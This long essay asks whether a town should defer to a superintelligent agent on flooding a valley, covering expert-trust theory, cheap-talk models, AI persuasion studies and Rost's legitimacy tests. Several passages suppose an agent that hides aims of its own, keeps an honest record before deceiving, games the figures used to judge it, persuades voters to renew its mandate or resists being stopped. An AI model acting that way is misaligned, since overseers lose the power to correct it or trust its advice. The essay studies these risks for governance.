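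The philosopher Connie Rosati denies that the idea of an ideal adviser is coherent. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service explains her argument by comparing two choices. You can try peach and liquorice ice cream and remain the same judge of both. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person, and no one can be both kinds at once.

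One reply, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, is that the adviser isn't needed. If a man is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, a superintelligence could model how he makes decisions, separate what he values from what he believes, and replace the false belief, without having to imagine him living every possible life. This works for the bleach, but for Ruth the agent would first have to separate what she values from how she decides, and Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that it can't do this from her behaviour alone.

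The philosopher Krister Bykvist avoids the comparison in another way. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, he argues that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt had you never led it. Ruth's present horror at the reservoir would then count for little against twenty contented years of sailing on it. But if the agent could make her content with anything, this view would need a way to exclude contentment the agent had produced on purpose.

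A more modest reply is that an adviser doesn't have to know everything. She doesn't need to live a second life to find out whether the slope is stable or how often the town will run short of water. If those facts were enough to change her mind, the agent would have found an ordinary mistake. If some well-informed versions of Ruth would choose the valley and others the reservoir, a defender of ideal advisers can say that neither choice is better for her.

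Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions what counts as "ideal". He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This version says the patterns are a little like happiness, but can't explain why they are good. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies. By hypothesis, he would want the machines if he went through the process that produced the other version. But a blow to the head could also change what he wants, so he needs a reason to trust one process and not the other.

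He considers three possible sources of that reason. The first is the process itself, which might, for example, provide full information. But a novel without a single false statement might turn an altruist into an egoist, and it is unclear whether she would have learned something or lost something. The second is his current attitudes toward the process, but these may be confused, and idealising was meant to correct them. The third is what his idealised self would think of the process, but this is circular, since he first has to know which self that is.

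Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Someone who looks after a robot puppy because he wrongly believes it can feel is making a mistake by his own standards, and more information would correct it. Many sensible ways of reflecting may lead to the same answer, in which case it hardly matters which one we call ideal. Where they differ, Carlsmith thinks we have to choose how much authority to give each, and that in choosing we partly decide who to be.

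### A month of reflection

A simple experiment could test part of the agent's claim. Before anyone discusses the reservoir further, the agent could make a sealed list of how each voter would vote after a month of reading and meetings. Somebody else would run the meetings so that the agent couldn't make its own forecast come true. Each voter would also forecast their own vote. To show that it knows the voters better than they know themselves, the agent would have to be more accurate than they are, and more accurate than cruder guesses based on the first vote or on where each person lives.

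The total vote wouldn't show whether the agent knew which objectors would change their minds. Suppose that all 380 supporters still vote yes after the month, and that half of the objectors change their minds, 150 of the 300 whom the agent labelled and 160 of the 320 whom it didn't. The reservoir now has 690 votes, close to the forecast of 680, but the labelled objectors were no more likely to change their minds than the others. If 270 of the 300 had changed their minds and only 30 of the 320, the total would be 680 and the agent would have been able to tell which people were likely to change their minds.

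The town could also vary how Ruth spends the month. She might favour the reservoir after a month with the engineers but oppose it after a month with the families in the valley. An agent that correctly predicted both results would know more than Ruth does about how her opinion would change, but it still couldn't tell from its predictions which month's result should count.

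## Can people check a judge more capable than themselves?

A month of reflection would test the agent's forecast of the vote. Many of its other claims have no such test, and the town has to decide whether to trust them without knowing what the agent knows. Socrates raises this problem in one of Plato's dialogues, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

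### What a layperson can go on

A layperson who hears conflicting experts can try to settle the question himself, or he can try to work out which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the first approach extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

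1. *Arguments.* How well does each expert defend her view and answer her rival?
2. *Agreement.* Do other experts take her side?
3. *Appraisals.* What do people who are qualified to assess experts think of her? Degrees and licences count here.
4. *Interests.* Does she gain anything if people believe her?
5. *Track record.* How often has she been right before?

Goldman doesn't expect a novice to follow most of an expert's argument. But if one expert answers every point her rival makes and he never answers hers, that is some sign that she knows more. Goldman puts much less faith in quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. A large gap in ability undermines even the sign he trusts more. If the agent would out-argue the town's engineer whether or not the dam was safe, its winning is no evidence that the dam is safe. The town could ask an equally capable agent to argue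 the other side, but the townspeople would still have to judge the debate.

Agreement between agents is a better check, as long as the agents are independent. On the earlier figures, building is 83% likely to be right when the agent's answer is yes and the town votes no. If a second agent, also right 90% of the time and with independent errors, gives the same answer, the figure rises to about 98%. If the second agent is a copy of the first, the figure stays at 83%. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. A follower who agrees with him only 80% of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. The town can find out who built each agent without understanding how either reasons, but agents from different companies might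 still share mistakes if they learned from much the same material.

Appraisals mostly move the problem to the appraiser. No human examiner could certify an agent's most advanced reasoning, so another agent would have to do it, and somebody would have to certify that agent.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, but the gap still gives readers reason to be careful. The town can likewise ask who owns the agent and who would get the contract for the dam. It would be much harder to find out whether the agent has aims of its own.

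### Claims that never become checkable

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can judge some of an expert's past claims, because they can sometimes check later what they couldn't work out at the time. Most people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for himself. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still feel that the room is cool again. If an expert keeps getting such things right, and lucky guesses are unlikely because there were thousands of possible answers, the novice can infer that she knows something he doesn't.

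This evidence survives any gap in ability, because the novice never has to follow the reasoning. Whether the town can use it depends on what the agent has claimed:

| The agent's claim | How the town could check it |
|---|---|
| "Without a reservoir, you will run short of water within ten years" | Wait ten years |
| "After reflection, 680 of you would approve" | Hold the month of discussion and vote again |
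| "You should flood the valley" | No obvious way |

The town could not fully check the judge's verdict by building the reservoir and asking people twenty years later whether they were glad. People might be glad only because they had got used to it, and they would never see how those years would have gone if the valley had stayed dry. The town would also have to assume that being glad is what matters.

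The town might instead test the agent on moral questions that people are already sure about, such as whether slavery was wrong. An agent that failed would be untrustworthy, but one that passed might only have learned the answers from us. A harder test would be to train an agent only on text written before 1700 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. Passing would be impressive, though some people opposed slavery even then and the agent might have copied them. We would still be marking both tests by our own moral views, so neither could show that the agent was right where it disagreed with us.

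A record of good forecasts is only partly relevant to a value judgement. If an agent has forecast rainfall well, people have good reason to trust the parts of its recommendation that depend on rainfall. But even a thousand correct forecasts wouldn't reveal whether it gives too little weight to people's homes.

### How much suspicion it takes to cancel the agent's word

A good record also doesn't show that the agent is honest, because a dishonest agent may build the same one. An accountant planning one large theft keeps accurate books until then, and an agent that wanted the reservoir for its own purposes would have good reason to forecast the rainfall correctly.

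Let q be the chance that the agent says "build" whatever the truth is. The other figures stay as they were, with the town right 65% of the time and a sincere agent right 90% of the time. When the agent says yes and the town votes no, the odds that building is right are

(0.9 + 0.1q) / (0.1 + 0.9q) × 0.35 / 0.65

The first fraction compares how often the agent would say yes if building were right with how often it would say yes if building were wrong. The second compares how often the town would say no in each case. With q at zero, the odds that building is right are nearly 5 to 1, the original 83%. They fall to even when q reaches about 45%. Beyond that, the town should think its own vote more likely to be right.

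Making the agent more intelligent hardly moves this threshold. Even if it were never wrong when sincere, the threshold would rise only to about 54%. But the threshold falls a long way if wrongly flooding the valley would be worse than wrongly leaving it dry. If it would be twice as bad, the town should build only if building is at least two-thirds likely to be right, and a q of about 16% is enough to rule out building.

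An agent of this kind never says no dishonestly, so if the town had voted to build and the agent advised against it, the town should still think the agent 83% likely to be right. A homeowner can reason the same way about a builder who tells her she doesn't need a new roof.

Current language models may lean in the other direction. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in moral dilemmas they consistently favoured inaction over action and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". The town could check for the second habit by asking the agent separately whether the town should build the reservoir and whether it should leave the valley dry. If the agent says no both times, at least one answer doesn't reflect a view about the valley. The town could also send obviously bad proposals to see whether the agent approves everything. Neither check would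 catch an agent that was dishonest only about this reservoir.

### An adviser who wants a slightly higher dam

An adviser may also care about the truth but have slightly different goals from yours. A builder who knows exactly what your house needs may recommend a little more. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

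Suppose the town has to choose the height of a dam. The right height is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale, and only the agent knows it. The town's loss is the square of its error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agent wants the dam 0.1 higher than is right for the town, and the town knows this.

The agent can't simply tell the town the right height. If the town believed it, the agent would add 0.1 to get the dam it wanted. If the town then subtracted 0.1 from whatever it heard, the agent would add 0.2 instead, and so on. But the town can believe a vaguer message:

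- *"Low"* means that the right height is below 0.3, and the town builds to 0.15.
- *"High"* means that it is above 0.3, and the town builds to 0.65.

If the right height is 0.2, the agent wants a dam of 0.3. Exaggerating would produce a dam of 0.65, which is much too high even for the agent, so it truthfully says "low". The line falls at 0.3 because, when that is the right height, the agent wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two dams on offer.

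Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert in this kind of model always reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist and confirmed the theorem. A smaller bias allows more precise advice. With a bias of 0.01 the agent could use seven categories, while with a bias of 0.25 or more it could tell the town nothing useful. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent in the model already knows the right height exactly.

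The town could also let the agent choose the height. The economist Wouter Dessein compared the two arrangements in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). An agent in charge would always build 0.1 too high, and the town would lose 0.01. On average, the town would lose 0.031 if it made the best use of the agent's advice and 0.083 if it ignored the advice and built to 0.5. Taking advice therefore loses the town about three times as much as handing over the decision. Dessein shows more generally that delegating is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with the uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the outcome worse, unless the conflict is extreme.

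This is a problem for anyone who would take the agent's advice but keep the decision in order to get better results. Someone who keeps the decision because they believe the agent has no right to rule can accept worse results.

The comparison also assumes that the town knows how far the agent's aims differ from its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent wants the dam 1.0 too high instead of 0.1. If the town delegates, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so it would do better to ignore the agent. It could also delegate but cap the dam's height. The table gives the town's expected loss under each arrangement.

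| What the town does | The bias is certainly 0.1 | 10% chance that the bias is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates with no limit | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| Delegates, with a cap at 1 | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| Delegates, with a cap at 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Makes the best use of its advice | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Ignores it and builds to 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A cap at 1 removes most of the danger and never stops the agent from building the right dam. Advice then does about as well as capped delegation, because an agent with the larger bias can only keep saying "high", and the town allows for that by building slightly lower. The tighter cap does best, even though the right height is sometimes above it. To set a cap, the town needs to know what the worst dams would look like and be able to stop the agent from building them, but it doesn't need to understand the agent's reasoning.

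That last condition is hard to meet with a superior intelligence. A dam's height is a single number that anyone can measure, whereas an agent with wider powers could do harm in ways nobody had thought to limit. Whether to flood the valley at all is also a yes-or-no decision, so a cap there amounts to a veto. Dessein's exception for extreme conflicts is then relevant, because the town can't rule one out.

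In the model, the town also can't verify anything the agent tells it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with an older approach in which experts can withhold information but can't lie, because others can check what they say. The listener can then treat silence as bad news, as a house buyer might if the seller refused to show her a survey. The more of the agent's claims the town can check, the closer it is to that listener's position.

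### Whether people notice when a persuader is wrong

If people could tell good arguments from bad ones, arguments might still be useful evidence about the agent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for a median of 14 minutes.

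The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each, and the best could win £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems beat the debaters by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

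When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

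These results suggest that winning an argument is poor evidence, and they also matter for the month of reflection. Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. If the agent converted 48% of the town's 620 objectors and lost no supporters, the reservoir would get 678 votes, almost exactly the 680 forecast. The forecast would look accurate whether the objectors had reflected or had merely met a good persuader. Even at 24%, the rate for the least persuasive group of humans, the reservoir would win a majority.

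That calculation uses a rate from other topics, and the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation about four and a half months later. A second vote held a year after the agent's last conversation with anyone would therefore be a better test than one held the next day.

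The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, and a trusted neighbour might be more persuasive than a debater. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments don't show that an AI would try to persuade people unprompted. We can't extend the numbers to a superintelligence, which might find a far more effective method than piling up claims, or might be limited by how much people can absorb in a quarter of an hour.

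### Trusting AI less and following it anyway

People often say they don't trust machines on moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises 2025 experiments by Simon Myers and Jim Everett. They found that people distrust utilitarian advisers, who care only about producing the best overall results, and expect AI advisers to be utilitarian. This distrust would be a useful safeguard if it made people harder to influence.

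Trusting an adviser less doesn't seem to make people less influenced by its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas that pitted their own interests against someone else's. All the advice came from a language model, but some participants thought it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy, yet both groups moved towards the advice equally.

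A second study comes close to testing Goldman's advice about track records. Participants first got advice from a real language model that the researchers had set up to be either sensible or inappropriate and rambling. The same model then appeared to advise them on new dilemmas. Its earlier performance made no difference to how much it persuaded them. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although obviously absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer by whether it seems good enough.

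That habit would catch an agent that recommended 4,000 pills, but not one that made plausible mistakes. The dilemmas were minor, though, and people may look harder at an adviser's record before a decision as serious as flooding a valley.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same gap between trust and influence in a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, and they shifted more when the advice appealed to duties and rules than when it was utilitarian. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* that people's trust also depends on how well an AI's style of communication suits the seriousness of the situation. A superior intelligence could presumably adopt whatever style people trusted,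 and could choose whether to explain the reservoir to them in terms of duties or results.

None of these experiments tested whether following the advice left people better off. Their distrust had little effect, which might be fortunate if the adviser were much wiser than they were, but they would apparently have followed a worse adviser just as readily.

### People who hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations rather than situations designed by researchers. It covered 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. An AI system sorted them so that no researcher had to read them. It looked for conversations in which users risked coming to believe something false, adopting Claude's values in place of their own, or letting Claude make choices that didn't reflect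 what they cared about.

In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the town's vote, someone is deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, press him into thinking that economic needs should come first, or write a public comment for him that doesn't express his view. Sharma and colleagues ask whether deferring leads to one of these results, and don't treat it as harmful in itself.

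Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. People who handed over moral judgement asked questions such as "am I wrong" and usually accepted the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written and regretted it, and some of these people later told the AI "It wasn't me."

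Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what someone values or does next. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no clear case of someone adopting values that weren't their own, but a person who had done so might never notice. The AI that sorted the conversations made mistakes, the data cover only one company's assistant, and two of the four authors work for that company. Claude in 2025 was also far from a superior intelligence. People who ask it whether they are wrong may just want reassurance, and the figures can't show how many would defer to something that did know better.

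The ratings are perhaps more troubling for the town. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which people had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower where people had visibly acted or judged against their own values, often because they already regretted it. If the town surveyed its voters a year after they followed the agent's advice, some might say they regretted it, but those who still believed something false would probably say the agent had been very helpful.

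## What would make such oversight legitimate?

Even if the town can't fully check the agent's work, it can limit what the agent may decide and for how long, and choose who can stop it. People already set terms like these for central bankers and judges, whose work most people couldn't check either.

### Six tests for an artificial governor

Rost proposes six tests for any plan to give an artificial agent a role in government. He takes most of them from what political theorists demand of unelected institutions, and shows how each applies to an existing one.

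| Test | What the town would ask | Existing case | What a remedy would take, according to Rost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could everyone accept the reasons for its power? | A risk-scoring program used in sentencing | New theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and does anything happen if it does badly? | Central banks | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can we correct it or switch it off? | Roman dictators | Technical progress |
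| Non-domination | Can we contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | New theory |
| Limited scope | Does it decide only what we can't decide well ourselves? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better design |
| Institutional resilience | Could we manage if it failed? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design |

Rost then applies the tests to a superior intelligence under favourable conditions. It has one limited task, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate regularly. It also sincerely tries to do its job. Rost argues that it would still fail the tests of legitimacy, non-domination, limited scope and resilience, because of the gap in ability itself.

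Rost thinks better design might fix the failures of scope and resilience. Scope tends to grow in three ways. Voters who like how the agent runs the dam may put it in charge of the roads too. During a flood it may take over the hospitals, and if that goes well nobody will object afterwards. And because water affects farming and housing, it is hard to say where a mandate over water ends. Rost suggests limits that are hard to loosen, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. For resilience, he suggests using several agents that check one another, so that the town doesn't depend on a single one.

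He thinks legitimacy is harder to establish because people may be unable to follow the agent's reasons, a problem he distinguishes from secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Its developer kept the workings secret. The court let judges consult the scores, with warnings, but said the scores could not determine a sentence. Publishing the formula would have ended the secrecy, but disclosure wouldn't help if no human could understand the agent's reasoning.

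Rost adds that an agent restricted to reasoning we can follow would lose its advantage over us. This seems too strong, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. The agent might design a dam that no engineer would have thought of but that any good engineer could verify. It is less clear how we could check a judgement that water matters more than the valley.

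### Rulers who think roughly as we do

Rost traces the failures to an assumption that theories of government seldom state, which is that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He calls this cognitive comparability. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to assess the reasons for their laws. Pettit's theory requires them to recognise arbitrary interference in order to contest it, and Raz's requires them to be able to judge an authority's record.

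Small children already live under people who reason far better than they do, although Rost believes that superintelligence is the first case to break this assumption. We accept the children's situation partly because other adults, such as teachers and judges, reason about as well as parents and can tell when a parent is doing badly. A superior intelligence might have no overseer of similar ability except another superior intelligence.

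The assumption also explains why the checks would weaken together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to a legislature, which can replace its governor. Suppose that published reasons, questioning and replacement would each stop a particular abuse 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that all three work when the overseers understand what the agent is doing, which is 70% of the time, and fail when they don't. All three then fail 30% of the time, about eleven times as often.

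Some checks work even if people don't understand the agent's reasoning. For example, if its mandate ends each year unless 501 voters renew it, voters can let it lapse. But this works only if the agent then stops, and it might be very good at persuading people to renew. Much therefore depends on corrigibility, meaning that the agent doesn't resist being stopped or corrected. Rost finds no proven way to achieve this, whether by giving the agent good values or by making resistance impossible. Rost leaves open the possibility that the agent would conclude for itself that it governs better when people trust it.

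### Whether anyone passes all six

Rost treats each test as necessary, so a proposal that fails even one is inadequate. Yet he grants that existing institutions don't fully pass. Critics say voters have too little political control over the European Commission. If enough national parliaments object that an issue should be left to member states, the Commission has to review its proposed law but may keep it. The international board set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor the financial system can't enforce its own standards. Applied strictly, the rule would make all of these inadequate, along with the agent.

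It is more plausible that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that strength on one test can partly make up for weakness on another, than that none of them is legitimate. For example, people tolerate an obscure central banker because they can remove him.

Rost's main conclusion still holds after this change. If a wide gap in ability weakens several checks at once, they are less able to make up for one another. The looser rule does help agents with a smaller advantage. An agent that only forecast river levels might be acceptable even if it explained itself poorly, provided the town could switch to another supplier whenever its forecasts were wrong.

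A defender of deferring could object that the tests come from democratic theory, so anything so far above us was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, but this shows only that they can distinguish between institutions that humans run. His better reply is that we should ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies in the agent or in the theory. A defender might also say that a well-governed town doesn't need reasons it can follow as long as the results are good. Someone would still have to establish that the results were good, and Rost thinks the agent might be the only one able to tell whether the town was measuring the right things.

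### What central banks and courts can teach

Legislatures let central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy in the short term and let prices rise later. Several checks keep the arrangement under control. The bank has a narrow task, often an inflation target. It publishes minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators who have economists on their staff, and politicians choose the next governor. Anyone can see that inflation is 6% when the target is 2%, even though few citizens could build a model of the economy.

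A legislature usually can't reverse a central bank's interest rate decision, but it can change the bank's mandate. Judges are even harder to remove than central bankers, and no one may dismiss them for an unwelcome verdict. But a higher court can overturn their rulings, the legislature can change the law for future cases, and judges must give reasons that a patient reader can follow.

Some powers are much harder for people to take back than others. The European Central Bank's mandate, for example, is in a treaty, and every member state would have to agree to change it. So the town can't reject the agent merely because dismissing it would be slow.

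The agent would differ from a central bank in other ways. A legislature understands enough of what its central bank does to monitor it, but the agent would understand the town much better than the town understood the agent. The agent could also predict which figures people would use to judge it, and improve those figures. A legislature that loses faith in the bank's governor can appoint someone with different views, but the agent's replacement might be a later version of the same system.

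Rome had a stricter arrangement, under which the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, with orders to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that a dictator belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and that he would lose reputation and political support if he refused. An artificial agent might have no such reason to give up power.

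The reservoir decision is harder to reverse than an interest rate. A bad rate does damage, but the bank can change it at the next meeting. If the agent floods the valley and the town dismisses the agent the next morning, the valley is still under water. So the town has to be able to stop a decision like this one before anyone carries it out.

### What European law already limits

The European Union has the most developed rules on machine judgement of people, though some of them don't apply yet.

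| Rule | What it does | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts serious decisions about a person that a machine makes alone | Applies |
| AI Act, social scoring | Bans some ways of scoring people by their behaviour or character | Applies |
| AI Act, emotions | Bans inferring emotions at work and in education | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions | Applies on paper, with nothing yet to apply to |
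| AI Act, human oversight | Requires that people be able to understand and override high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. These rights support what theorists call contestability, people's power to challenge a judgement about them and have it changed.

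The town could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk sign whatever the agent decided. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, if the clerk drew strongly on the agent's labels when striking out votes, the labelling might count as the decision.

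The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers systems that rate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to people's behaviour. Listing 300 voters as biased probably wouldn't violate the ban, but denying them council housing because of the list might. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this a high threshold and notes that practices below it must still comply with the GDPR, which restricts the use of data revealing people's political opinions.

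The EU AI Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. *Recital 44* explains that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person isn't consistent. This is equally true at a town meeting, but the ban wouldn't stop the agent from reading faces there, though it might protect the clerk taking the minutes, who is at work. The town would have to tell people that the agent was reading their faces, under transparency rules in the Act that have applied since August 2026.

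Most of the remaining duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and democratic practices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Designers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used in these areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A public authority such as the town would have until August 2030 to comply if the agent was on the market before the relevant start date and its design didn't change significantly.

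The postponement also leaves the right to an explanation without effect until December 2027. Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask whoever used a high-risk system in making it what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to a working paper from the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the rules on classifying them apply. Even then, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the right will exclude safety components in the supply of water. A family in the town might therefore get an explanation if the agent helped to refuse them housing benefit, but not if it opened the sluices above their house.

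The oversight duty depends on the assumption Rost identified, because it requires overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits. If nobody could understand the agent well enough, the town might be unable to use it lawfully for high-risk purposes, or regulators might come to accept an overseer's signature as oversight.

Human institutions may not always write these rules alone. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects advanced AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce laws, including those that govern them. Yet we usually consider legal institutions legitimate partly because they come from humans. Someone also has to answer for the agent's mistakes. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states could make AI systems legal persons but at present shouldn't, partly because companies could use them to avoid liability. If the dam burst and the agent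 were the only defendant, the families could win their case but receive no money.

### What developers promise and what the public wants

Developers have their own rules for how their models should treat human decisions. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the company's models to stay within the scope of action that people have agreed to and not to pursue goals of their own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) asks the model to respect people's right to make choices within their own purview. For example, if a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is poor, Claude may voice its concerns but should then fix the bug the programmer's way.

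Anthropic's document also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Claude may disagree openly or refuse to take part, but shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. The document also warns against giving AI high-stakes power that nobody could take back.

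An agent that followed these rules would have advised the town and then accepted the vote. But the rules describe what the developers are aiming for, and their models don't always behave that way. The developers can also rewrite the rules, and Anthropic has the final say on questions of safety for its models. A republican would point out that this makes the agent answerable to its maker and gives the town no control. The town might do better with rules it had helped to write. Rost cites research in which constitutions written through public deliberation guided AI systems as effectively as expert-written ones.

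Others want the public to be asked before anyone builds a superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 133,000 people had signed by the time Rost wrote. The statement doesn't define how much support would be strong, or whether a country that wanted superintelligence could outvote one that didn't. It also covers only development, and someone might consent to a laboratory building the agent without agreeing to be governed by it.

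In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, released at about the same time, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on this subject, so independent surveys are more useful. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025. Roughly three-quarters were happy for AI to help forecast the weather, but about six in ten wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Yet in a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans supported giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm, though this may have reflected their view of their politicians more than their view of the algorithm.

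None of these surveys asked about an agent that had proved itself for thirty years, and opinions of such an agent might differ. Polls also measure attitudes and don't grant authority. Even if 90% of the town told a pollster they would trust the agent with the valley, they would not have set a mandate, an end date or a way to appeal.

### Four powers over one valley

The five positions differ on what is required before the agent may forecast the vote, recommend the reservoir, label individual voters or make a decision that binds everyone.

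| Position | Forecast | Advise | Label individual voters | Make the binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to it | A good record of such forecasts | Good reason to think it honest | Proof that it is accurate about individuals | A separate grant of power, since the principle covers only belief |
| Take its advice only | Freedom to disbelieve it | Its reasons, and time to question them | A chance for each voter to reply | A justification that all qualified points of view could accept |
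| Refuse for freedom's sake | Someone able to expose a misleading forecast | No penalty for ignoring it | A right to have the label changed | Voters or courts able to stop it |
| Refuse out of loyalty | Nothing special | Humans still choose the town's aims | Humans decide what counts as a prejudice | Human control, whatever its record |
| Object to the sorting | Totals only, with no names | Answers to objections, not diagnoses of them | The voter's consent | No vote discounted because of its motive |

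The town could satisfy the whole first column. It could have the agent seal its forecast until after the vote, to avoid influencing anyone, and then publish it beside the result. Advice needs a little more, starting with an answer to Goldman's question about who gains if people believe the agent. From December 2027, EU law may also treat an agent that tries to influence how people vote as high-risk.

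The town has least reason to grant the agent the power to label individual voters. It can publish a forecast and count the votes without a list of names, so even someone who would believe every label has no public use for one. A voter who wants to know how the agent judges her own reasons could ask it to tell her privately, and could have it delete the answer.

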